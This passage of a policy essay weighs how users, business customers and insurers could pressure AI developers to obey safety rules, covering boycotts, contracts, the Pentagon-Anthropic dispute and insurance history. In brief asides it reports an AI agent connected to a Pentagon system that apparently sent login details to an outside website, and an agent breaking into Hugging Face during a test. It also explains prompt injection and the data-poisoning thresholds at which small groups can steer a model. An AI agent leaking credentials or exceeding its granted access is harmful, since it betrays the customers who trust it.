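If the signal appears in one in 10,000 of the other data points, a group supplying 1% of the data succeeds at least 99% of the time, and a group supplying 0.1% succeeds at least 90% of the time. For a group supplying 0.01%, the minimum success rate given by the formula is close to zero. Very small groups can therefore have a large effect, but only if their share of the data exceeds a threshold that depends on how rare their signal is. Hardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on a language model that classified freelancers' CVs by skill.

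This is very different from a data strike, where a group of 1% would hardly matter. But success here means getting the system to respond in a particular way. A group could do that without costing the company anything, and so without giving it any reason to obey a safety rule.

These findings carry over poorly to chatbots. The companies in the simulations lost data that their systems needed, but AI developers have already trained their models on huge amounts of web pages, books and other material. Deleting an account does not change a model that has already been trained. If users withhold new conversations, a developer can still train its next model on stored material, paid experts' work, text produced by other models, and the conversations of everyone who stays. The value of r in the decision rule, which is the share of the loss that the developer recovers, would therefore be close to one.

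A film recommender also needs data on each person's tastes, which a chatbot can do without. The result from Hardt and colleagues depends on the company training on the group's data more or less as supplied, but developers filter and select their training data. Even 0.1% of the data for a large language model would be an enormous amount for volunteers to produce. Deliberately altering that data could also make a model less reliable for everyone, so a government could hardly support it as a way to enforce a safety rule.

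Recent conversations are still valuable because they show developers what people want and where models fail. Specialists whose questions are hard to imitate may have some leverage, particularly if they work for large customers that can negotiate jointly over data. But developers can also use these conversations to find dangerous behaviour, so a data strike for safety could leave them with less evidence of the problems that need fixing.

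### Easy to switch, hard to judge

Chatbot users can usually switch fairly easily. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people in online technology communities in late 2025. Of 170 active users who gave full answers on this point, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months, and 53% at least three. Respondents were mostly enthusiasts and technology workers, so the figures are probably lower for the general public.

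Easy switching makes a boycott easier both to join and to abandon. Somebody who already pays for both ChatGPT and Claude loses little by cancelling one and can return when a better model comes out. But habit limits switching. In the survey, people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who came to it from a competitor. The GPT-4o campaign suggests that some users are much more attached than that. King describes consumers in general as having an "empowered voice but weak behavioral will" (Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*).

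When free users leave a chatbot, the developer no longer pays to serve them, which offsets some of the revenue it loses from cancelled subscriptions. Suppose that 1,000 people leave, of whom 50 were paying $20 a month and 950 were free users who each cost the developer 50 cents a month in computing. The developer loses $1,000 a month in subscriptions but saves $475 on the free users, for a net loss of $525, not counting what it saves on the subscribers. If free users see advertisements, their departure could add to the loss instead. Cancelled subscriptions are therefore a better measure of a campaign's financial effect than signatures.

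Users also have trouble judging whether a developer is safe. They can tell if a chatbot flatters them or gives a wrong answer, but not whether the company tested it properly for catastrophic risks or hid an incident from regulators. A company could break a safety rule for months without the product changing.

The problems users do notice may even lead developers to weaken safety measures. Awan and colleagues asked people to rate nine possible reasons for choosing a chatbot, including price, speed and content policy. The list didn't include the developer's record on safety testing, so the survey can't show how much people would have valued it. But when respondents described their frustrations in their own words, they most often complained about false answers and content filters. Some filters are clumsy and don't improve safety, but a developer may also gain customers by loosening the ones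 that do.

A government could help users act by publishing clear findings about which developers have broken a safety rule, much as food inspectors publish hygiene ratings for restaurants. These findings would give journalists something specific to report, and King's work suggests that press coverage matters more than the number of people who sign up to a boycott. Organisers could also promise to end a boycott on the day the regulator confirms that the developer has complied.

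## Business and government customers: refusing to buy

A company that buys AI for thousands of employees can question the developer before paying, write the answers into a contract, and end the contract if the developer breaks it, while an individual subscriber can only cancel. Large customers also spend enough that a developer notices when one leaves.

### A few large accounts

Anthropic had to publish details of its income before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay based on usage. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue from January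 to September, though none provided more than 10%.

thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $33 billion. Each of the five largest customers therefore paid an average of roughly $180 million a month, as much as nine million people would pay for $20 subscriptions. The QuitGPT boycott claimed only 700,000 pledges to cancel.

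Kahn writes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let business customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and must pay for much of it regardless of how much its customers use. If a large customer left, Anthropic would have to find another use for the reserved computing or pay for it to sit idle.

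Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that set a minimum spend. A customer that takes the discount gives up most of its power to leave over a broken safety rule, unless the contract allows cancellation for that reason.

### From questionnaire to termination

Some customers already ask for more than a good model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, observes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies require documented data handling, the ability to audit, and a supplier they can hold liable. They could add compliance with a safety rule to these demands. Suppose a bank wants its AI supplier to obey SB 53. It could proceed as follows:

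1. **Questionnaire.** Before choosing a supplier, the bank asks each developer whether it follows its published safety framework and how it reports incidents.
2. **Contract term.** The bank turns the important answers into promises. The developer might have to send it a copy of every incident report that it files with the state.
3. **Audit.** The bank, or an auditor it appoints, can inspect the evidence.
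4. **Notice.** If the developer breaks a promise, the bank suspends its use of the model and gives the developer 30 days to put things right.
5. **Termination.** If the developer does nothing, the bank leaves without paying the rest of its minimum spend.

The fourth step gives the condition much of its influence on the developer. The developer knows exactly what to fix, and the bank has agreed in writing to remain a customer if it does, an assurance few boycotters can offer.

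Governments already put similar terms into contracts for other purposes. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to obtain inspection and audit rights from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A supplier that breaks the standard gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the supplier pays for removing the model.

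A contract can also be stricter than a safety law. A standard Pentagon clause gives contractors 72 hours to report certain cyber incidents, while SB 53 allows 15 days for critical safety incidents. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes a dispute in which the clause may matter. In October 2026 WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system for about two months, and that the agent appeared to have sent login details to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. It is still unclear whether the clause applied, and a short deadline does little if the supplier and its customer disagree about whether there was anything to report.

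### Genetically modified food in Europe

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) food in Europe shows what can happen when large buyers turn against a technology. In 1996 two British supermarkets, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling GM tomato purée in clearly labelled tins, and it sold well. That autumn, shipments of American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Soya was in a large share of processed food, so shoppers could no longer easily avoid GM ingredients.

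Greenpeace and other groups pressured the supermarkets, which sold food under their own names and competed for the same shoppers. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. By the spring of 1999 the other major British supermarkets had made similar promises. The British arms of Unilever, Nestlé and Cadbury followed within days of one another.

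Governments then tightened their rules. In June 1999 five of them (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and it introduced those rules during that time. In 2018 European farmers still grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

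The supermarkets clearly caused part of this. No law made them remove the ingredients, and their decision gave food manufacturers a reason to pay for separate supplies of ordinary soya. It probably also left the biotechnology companies with fewer allies in the food industry when governments debated stricter rules.

But European opposition to GM food also had other causes, and some of it came before the retailers acted. In March 1996, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, but it damaged trust in the officials who were now vouching for GM food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. In early 1997, a year before Iceland's announcement, Austria and Luxembourg banned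 a GM maize that the EU had approved. Green parties had also joined several governments, and the EU's voting rules let a minority of countries hold up approvals. Supermarkets and politicians were partly responding to the same worried public, so the retailers may have made the new rules easier to pass, but they did not start the push for them.

Their refusal also had limits. Europe kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed because replacing it would have been expensive, and EU labelling rules exempted meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate it.

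AI differs from GM food in ways that make a similar refusal less likely. GM soya offered shoppers no noticeable benefit, and supermarkets could buy ordinary soya from Brazil. A business that gives up its AI supplier may lose a tool that its programmers use all day. Shoppers also feared for their own health, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people other than the customer.

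The campaigners' demand was also different, because they wanted GM food off the shelves and no safety test would have satisfied them. A government enforcing a safety rule needs customers who will come back once the developer complies. The campaigners' choice of target is easier to copy. As in the Boise Cascade campaign, they pressured retailers because few shoppers bought anything directly from Monsanto, the American company that developed the soya.

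### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, as a customer, put heavy pressure on Anthropic to remove safeguards. It had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. That September it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The dispute threatened a contract worth up to $200 million (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).

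On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later appeal ruling.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days. It also asked contractors to certify they were not using Anthropic's products (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

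Any customer can cancel a contract, but telling other companies to stop buying is closer to a regulator's sanction. When the Pentagon did this to Anthropic, the company challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **What the law covers** | The risk that an adversary compromises a national security system | The risk that "any person" sabotages or manipulates a system |
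| **Ruling** | August 27: the label was unlawful | September 25: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| **Main reason** | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic's restrictions could stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon needed |
| **Result** | A permanent ban on the broader label | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

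Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had already temporarily blocked the label in March. In August she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but that its broader measures were "illegal and baseless" (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). She noted that, days before applying the label, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology. That proposal is hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage the technology.

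The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could presumably use the same reasoning to label any of them a supply chain risk after they refuse a contract term.

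On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. That day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker (2026), *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Contractors that rely on Claude remain exposed for now, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the government "only had to win once" to create that risk.

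### What the label cost Anthropic

Anthropic told a court that the government's campaign could cost it billions of dollars (MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*). This is the company's own estimate, and no court has awarded damages on that scale (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

Anthropic's total revenue shows no obvious sign of the loss. The company took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, most of it before the label. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. At that rate, the $200 million contract was worth less than two days of revenue. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue (Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*), so most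 of any loss would have to come from contractors and other businesses deterred by the label.

Anthropic's estimate could still be right. A loss of $2 billion would be only about 6% of its revenue from January to September, and such fast growth could easily hide it. Anthropic also gained some customers from the dispute, since downloads of Claude jumped when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, but thezvi blames this mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. In its prospectus, Anthropic says only that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the dispute.

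The Pentagon's threat met most of the conditions for leverage. The Pentagon could make its contractors join in, and Anthropic knew before the deadline which contract term would end the dispute. Anthropic still refused, either because the expected loss was too small or because its leaders valued the two safeguards more than the money. A developer that was growing slowly, or that sold mostly to the military, might have given in. Google and OpenAI signed Pentagon contracts despite protests from their staff.

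The threat also worked against safety. If a state required developers to keep safeguards like those Anthropic kept, losing military customers would add to C, the cost of complying.

### Why customers stay

Even the Pentagon found it difficult to stop using Claude. It gave itself six months to remove the model, and was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran when Judge Lin first blocked the label, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

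Ordinary businesses also find it hard to switch suppliers. They connect a model to their own software, decide what it may access, and build prompts and tests around how it behaves. Much of that work has to be redone for a new supplier, even if its model is just as good. ITPro reports that in a 2026 poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. A developer that knows this will doubt a customer's threat to leave. The threat is more believable while the customer is still choosing a supplier, or when its contract comes up for renewal.

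Businesses do switch AI models when the savings are large enough. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to save several million dollars. He also examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run themselves, from four leading American developers fell from 62% of its traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. But use of those models still nearly tripled over the same six months because OpenRouter's total traffic grew so quickly.

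Growth also makes it easy for a developer to ignore individual customers who leave. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left. The figure would have been the same if a tenth of its customers had left over a safety violation and the rest had increased their spending tenfold.

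The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models may make it easier for customers to switch suppliers in future. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned them off for every customer to be sure of complying. A software executive told ITPro that teams that had planned for a model to disappear "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. A business that keeps a second supplier ready for such interruptions can also threaten more credibly to switch over safety concerns.

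But most businesses want AI that is reliable for their own use. Another executive advised ITPro's readers to ask AI suppliers which other companies those suppliers depend on and how much notice they give before changing a model. A developer could answer both questions well and still hide a serious incident from regulators. Lindy left to save money, and if thezvi is right about the third quarter, other customers were responding to model quality.

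Customers' interests come closest to the public's with AI agents. An agent that can break into Hugging Face during a test might also misuse the access a customer gives it, so a bank has a selfish reason to want incident reports. It has much less reason to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall on everyone and a single bank would gain little by paying more for a safer supplier.

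A government's own purchases are probably too small to put much pressure on a developer, at least in Anthropic's case. But it could give businesses a stronger reason to care about safety by requiring banks and other regulated companies to buy AI only under contracts with a standard safety clause. The clause would let them suspend payment when a regulator finds a violation, and require them to resume when the regulator confirms that the developer has fixed it. Each customer would act under its own contract, so it would not need to agree with its competitors to refuse jointly, an agreement that could break competition law.

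## Insurers: refusing or pricing cover

Large customers often expect an AI supplier to carry insurance, so insurers can also put pressure on a developer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, developers can hardly do business with big companies unless they have general liability and cyber policies. (Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a professional interest in the subject.)

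An insurer promises to pay certain losses, up to a limit, in return for a yearly premium. This can make accidents more likely, because a client has less reason to prevent a loss that somebody else will pay for, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to protect themselves against it, but their efforts may only offset the carelessness that insurance created. To help a government enforce a safety rule, they would have to make developers more careful than they would be without insurance.

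### Price, conditions and refusal

An insurer can charge careful clients less, insist on precautions as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure a client.

Insurance pricing has led some people to drive more safely. Trout cites a study of American motorists who let their insurer monitor their driving in exchange for a possible discount. They tended to be safer drivers already, and they became 30% safer.

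An AI developer would gain much less from a discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer buys $50 million of cover at a premium of 4%, or $2 million a year. A 25% discount for safer conduct would save it $500,000 a year. Anthropic takes in that much in about four minutes at its July run rate of $65 billion a year, so it would be unlikely to delay a model for the discount.

The insurer can't afford to offer a much larger discount, because it would pay for only a small part of a large accident. Insurers typically aim to pay out about half of what they collect. A $2 million premium therefore suggests an expected payout of $1 million a year, which could mean a 2% annual chance of paying the full $50 million. A safety measure that halved this chance would save the insurer an average of $500,000 a year, the same amount as the discount. But if the accident would cause $10 billion of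 harm, the measure would prevent an average of $100 million of it a year, 200 times what the insurer would save.

Conditions on cover are more direct. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, where users must prove their identity with something besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of a model that reads it. They could also require an outside audit. But a client will only accept an expensive condition if going without the policy would be worse.

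A refusal often does little harm to a large company. The developer in the example would lose its $50 million of cover but save the $2 million premium, so in an average year it would be $1 million better off. It would have to pay for its own losses in a bad year, but $50 million is less than seven hours of revenue for a company the size of Anthropic.

Now suppose the law barred developers from selling a model without cover. A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion would lose about $178 million in revenue for each day off the market. Within three days, it would lose more than the $400 million cost of complying in the earlier example.

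Customers and investors can have a similar effect without a law if enough of them refuse to deal with an uninsured developer. However, many insurers sell ordinary liability policies, so a developer turned down by one can usually try another.

A rich developer can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout expects the largest AI developers to do this if the law lets them. A captive would do little to make its parent more careful, because the parent controls it.

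### Steam boilers

Boiler insurance is an early example of insurers working to prevent accidents. According to the insurer HSB's own history, a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days in the 1850s, and most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. A group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought that inspections would make boilers safer and that insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected. In 1866, some of them helped found the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now known as HSB.

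Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* describes American boiler insurance around its fiftieth anniversary. Insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, just over a tenth of them dangerous. In the early years, a factory with two boilers might have paid $40 a year for $4,000 of cover, so the owner was largely paying for an engineer's visits.

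Several things made this work. An inspector could see a cracked plate and knew how to repair it. Owners also wanted to avoid explosions, which could wreck their factories, and Fitch points out that preventing an explosion was worth more to a manufacturer than compensation afterwards. For 17 years Hartford was the only American company selling boiler insurance, so an owner who disliked its standards could go without cover but could not find a more lenient American insurer.

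Fitch says that inspections reduced losses, but he doesn't compare insured boilers with similar uninsured ones. He also says that railways left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured, and that these had a very bad record. Explosions became noticeably rarer after the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, required its approval for the boilers' design, construction and inspection. The leading AI developers are also large enough to go without insurance, so they may need similar government oversight.

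### Nuclear power

The US government made insurance compulsory for nuclear power. In the 1950s, power companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable cover, which insurers were reluctant to offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 helped to persuade both by capping a plant owner's total liability, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains. In return, operators had to buy as much cover as private insurers would sell. Insurers pooled their money to supply it, and the pool became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

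ANI now covers up to $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). With 95 reactors, this second layer is worth about $15 billion. Sharing the excess gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at the other owners' plants.

ANI employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants, and it charges more for those they rate poorly. Its ratings tend to agree with the government regulator's reports. Trout also cites a 1981 study that used insurers' premiums to infer how likely they thought a serious accident was. The premiums implied damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers'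 estimate was closer.

The power companies also set up their own insurer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) explains that the insurer's members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The institute did not need to cancel any insurance, because the board and the regulator could act on its evidence.

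It is hard to tell how much insurers improved nuclear safety, because the government licensed and inspected the same plants. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the arrangement as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies. Insurers also concentrated on the claims they expected to pay. According to *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, ANI inspected plants to protect the pool's money at a time when claims over workers' routine exposure were becoming more likely. After inflation, ANI's maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957, so it has never risked much of its own money on a catastrophe.

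### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, resembles AI insurance more closely but is a less encouraging example. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers did little to reduce their clients' cyber risk.

Cyber insurers usually judge a client from a long questionnaire. A company can truthfully say it uses encryption even if the encryption is badly set up. Because insurers can't measure a client's security well, they base most premiums on its revenue and industry, and a company that spends more on security often pays no less for cover. A more thorough inspection would help, but insurers worry that it would annoy brokers and drive clients to competitors.

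Insurers do not always learn from the claims they pay. They often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation of an attack, and those lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because somebody might use the record in a lawsuit. This protects the client and the insurer from liability but makes future attacks harder to prevent.

Trout replies that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack led to about $3 billion in insured losses, yet that year American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums. However, an insurer can make money without making anyone safer. It can predict the total claims from thousands of clients without knowing which of them are careful, and it can exclude the worst disasters from its cover. Trout accepts that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers judge individual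 clients.

The two sides also disagree about what caused a sharp rise in claims that later led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Trout blames the Covid-19 pandemic, which sent people home to work on less secure systems. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic probably can't explain all of it.

### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

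*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* noted that insurers were already adding more AI exclusions to their policies in 2025. Many of these exclusions, however, apply to businesses that use AI rather than to its developers. Until recently, most policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, which insurers call "silent" cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is still silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

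Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Two narrower versions apply to parts of a policy, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can now use the exclusions. Verisk is also considering an exclusion for AI agents.

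Berkley, another insurer, has introduced an "absolute" exclusion in several specialist policies. According to another article in the National Law Review, such wording could reach any claim involving the use or failure of AI. Many businesses now have AI in their ordinary office software, so an insurer could try to use the exclusion in a wide range of disputes. Some insurers will probably cover AI for an extra premium instead. Marsh, the largest broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer excludes AI.

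These exclusions could also cost developers money. If a law firm's policy no longer covers mistakes made by generative AI, the firm might use AI less or ask its AI supplier to agree to pay any resulting claims. But a blanket exclusion applies to every developer's models, so a developer that obeys every safety rule would lose as much business as one that ignores them. The chance that the cost ends if the developer complies, q in the decision rule, is therefore close to zero.

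Insurers could restore cover for clients whose AI supplier has passed an outside audit. Clients would then have a financial reason to choose an audited supplier, which would give other developers a reason to pass the audit.

### Cover for the largest developers

The largest developers have ordinary business insurance, but they can't buy enough cover for the damage their models might do. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would be willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no one offers it.

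This shortage of cover weakens insurers' influence. A developer has little reason to change its behaviour to get a policy that nobody will sell it, and it is used to operating without one.

Smaller policies still have some value. Insurers that specialise in AI often run simulations to see how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. A policy shows investors and regulators that an outsider has assessed the risk and staked money on the result. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee who co-founded Trout's company, said in the autumn that the share sales planned by Anthropic and OpenAI were drawing attention to gaps in insurance. If future investors insisted on cover, insurers could demand more in return. But a test for errors would not show whether a developer had hidden an incident from a regulator, so insurers would have to check that separately.

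### Directors' cover and the White House accord

The White House accord has no legal penalties, but insurance might give its signatories a reason to take it seriously. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested this in a social media post that Hindustan Times reports. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to protect executives against personal claims, such as shareholder lawsuits. Sacks said an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the accord. For example, the insurer might argue that executives knew about the issue when they renewed the policy and failed to disclose it.

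Sacks did not say that a company would automatically lose its cover by breaking the accord. Even so, the threat of losing cover could influence executives more than the sums involved suggest. A $50 million claim is trivial for a leading developer but would ruin many individual directors. Companies often pay such claims on their executives' behalf, so executives would worry most about cases where the company could not pay.

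The suggestion could also backfire. If reporting a safety problem puts executives' own insurance at risk, they have a reason to discourage staff from reporting it. A better clause would protect executives who deal with a reported problem by a set deadline and remove cover from those who ignore it.

### Should the law require insurance?

Trout wants the law to require cover for catastrophes because the market does not supply enough of it. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue had already made the general case for relying on insurers, arguing that they sometimes have better information than governments and could do more to make people careful. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that regulators are not paid for performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

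In his 2024 paper, Trout applies the nuclear model to AI. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe caused by its model, even if it had taken reasonable care. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it. Trout thinks insurance would correct for overconfidence, since the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks. They might ignore an uncertain disaster years away, but they would have to pay a premium now. Insurance would also help where a disaster could cost more than a developer owns.

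Critics of regulation by insurance reply that insurers usually have little reason to invest in safety. If an insurer pays for research, its competitors can use the results for free, and a client that it has made safer can leave for a cheaper policy. Trout thinks this problem would largely disappear for insurance against AI catastrophes. The possible losses are so large that insurers would have to pool their money, as they did for nuclear power, which would leave little competition between them.

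His 2025 paper compares two ways to write the law:

| | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must insure** | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few leading developers |
| **What losses** | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes that insurers usually exclude |
| **How much cover** | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| **Who can provide it** | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Financially strong insurers, but no captives |

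Trout expects the weaker version to achieve little, because insurers would sell small policies and wait to see what claims came in. With billions of dollars at stake, they would have to study the risk beforehand. Discounts would also be worth more on a larger policy. At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, so a 25% discount would be worth $50 million. That is 100 times the discount in the first example, but still much less than the $400 million cost of complying.

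But insurers may not sell as much cover as developers would be required to buy. From conversations with insurers, Trout thinks they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at high prices, but that the market would probably fail well before $2 billion. He proposes encouraging developers to set up an insurer that they own together, and threatening to make insurance companies form a pool if the developers don't. A jointly owned insurer could borrow the developers' experts. The developers would not want to pay for each other's accidents, but they would all want low premiums and might prefer lenient inspections.

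Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could judge the risk, because of the same lack of data that led the two to favour reporting rules. Insurers would also struggle to spread the risk, because so many businesses rely on the same few models that one failure could lead them all to claim at once. Schwarcz and Wolff also fear that insurers would help developers avoid liability, for example with better legal advice or symbolic safeguards, without making the models safer.

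Insurers' record on unfamiliar dangers gives this view some support. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply, and at Chicago's O'Hare airport the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have recognised but bad at spotting new ones. He adds that governments did not foresee the attacks either.

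Trout also concedes that insurers would find it hard to tell a careful developer from a careless one. He argues that insurers could still charge a developer more as its models spread, which would discourage it from releasing them too widely or too quickly. But this pricing would not help governments enforce safety rules, because a developer would pay the same whether or not it obeyed them.

Boiler and nuclear inspectors could look for known defects and tell owners how to fix them. AI insurers can't yet do this reliably for catastrophic risks, but they could check whether a developer has obeyed a specific rule, such as publishing its safety framework, passing an audit or filing an incident report. They could do this without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The legislature could require insurers to make these checks a condition of cover. A published law that applied to every developer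 would avoid the problem in *Vullo*, where an official allegedly put private pressure on insurers.

The government would still have to be willing to let an insurer refuse cover. If a leading developer lost its cover and had to withdraw its models, thousands of businesses would lose tools they rely on, and politicians might quickly grant an exemption. A developer that expected this would not take the threat seriously. The law could instead start with a penalty that is easier to impose, such as making the developer pay a larger share of any loss itself, and allow a refusal only if the developer had not fixed the violation by a set date.

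## People harmed: lawsuits and settlements

Developers buy liability insurance because people can sue them. By mid-November 2026, bereaved families, a non-profit group and at least ten American states had sued OpenAI, and authors had sued Anthropic. The private suits impose direct costs on developers, while the state suits are a form of government enforcement.

### How a claim becomes a cost

A developer starts paying lawyers as soon as it is sued, long before a court decides the case. If the judge lets the case go ahead, it enters discovery, when each side must give the other its relevant documents. Claimants may find emails in which engineers warned about a product, and those emails can end up in open court.

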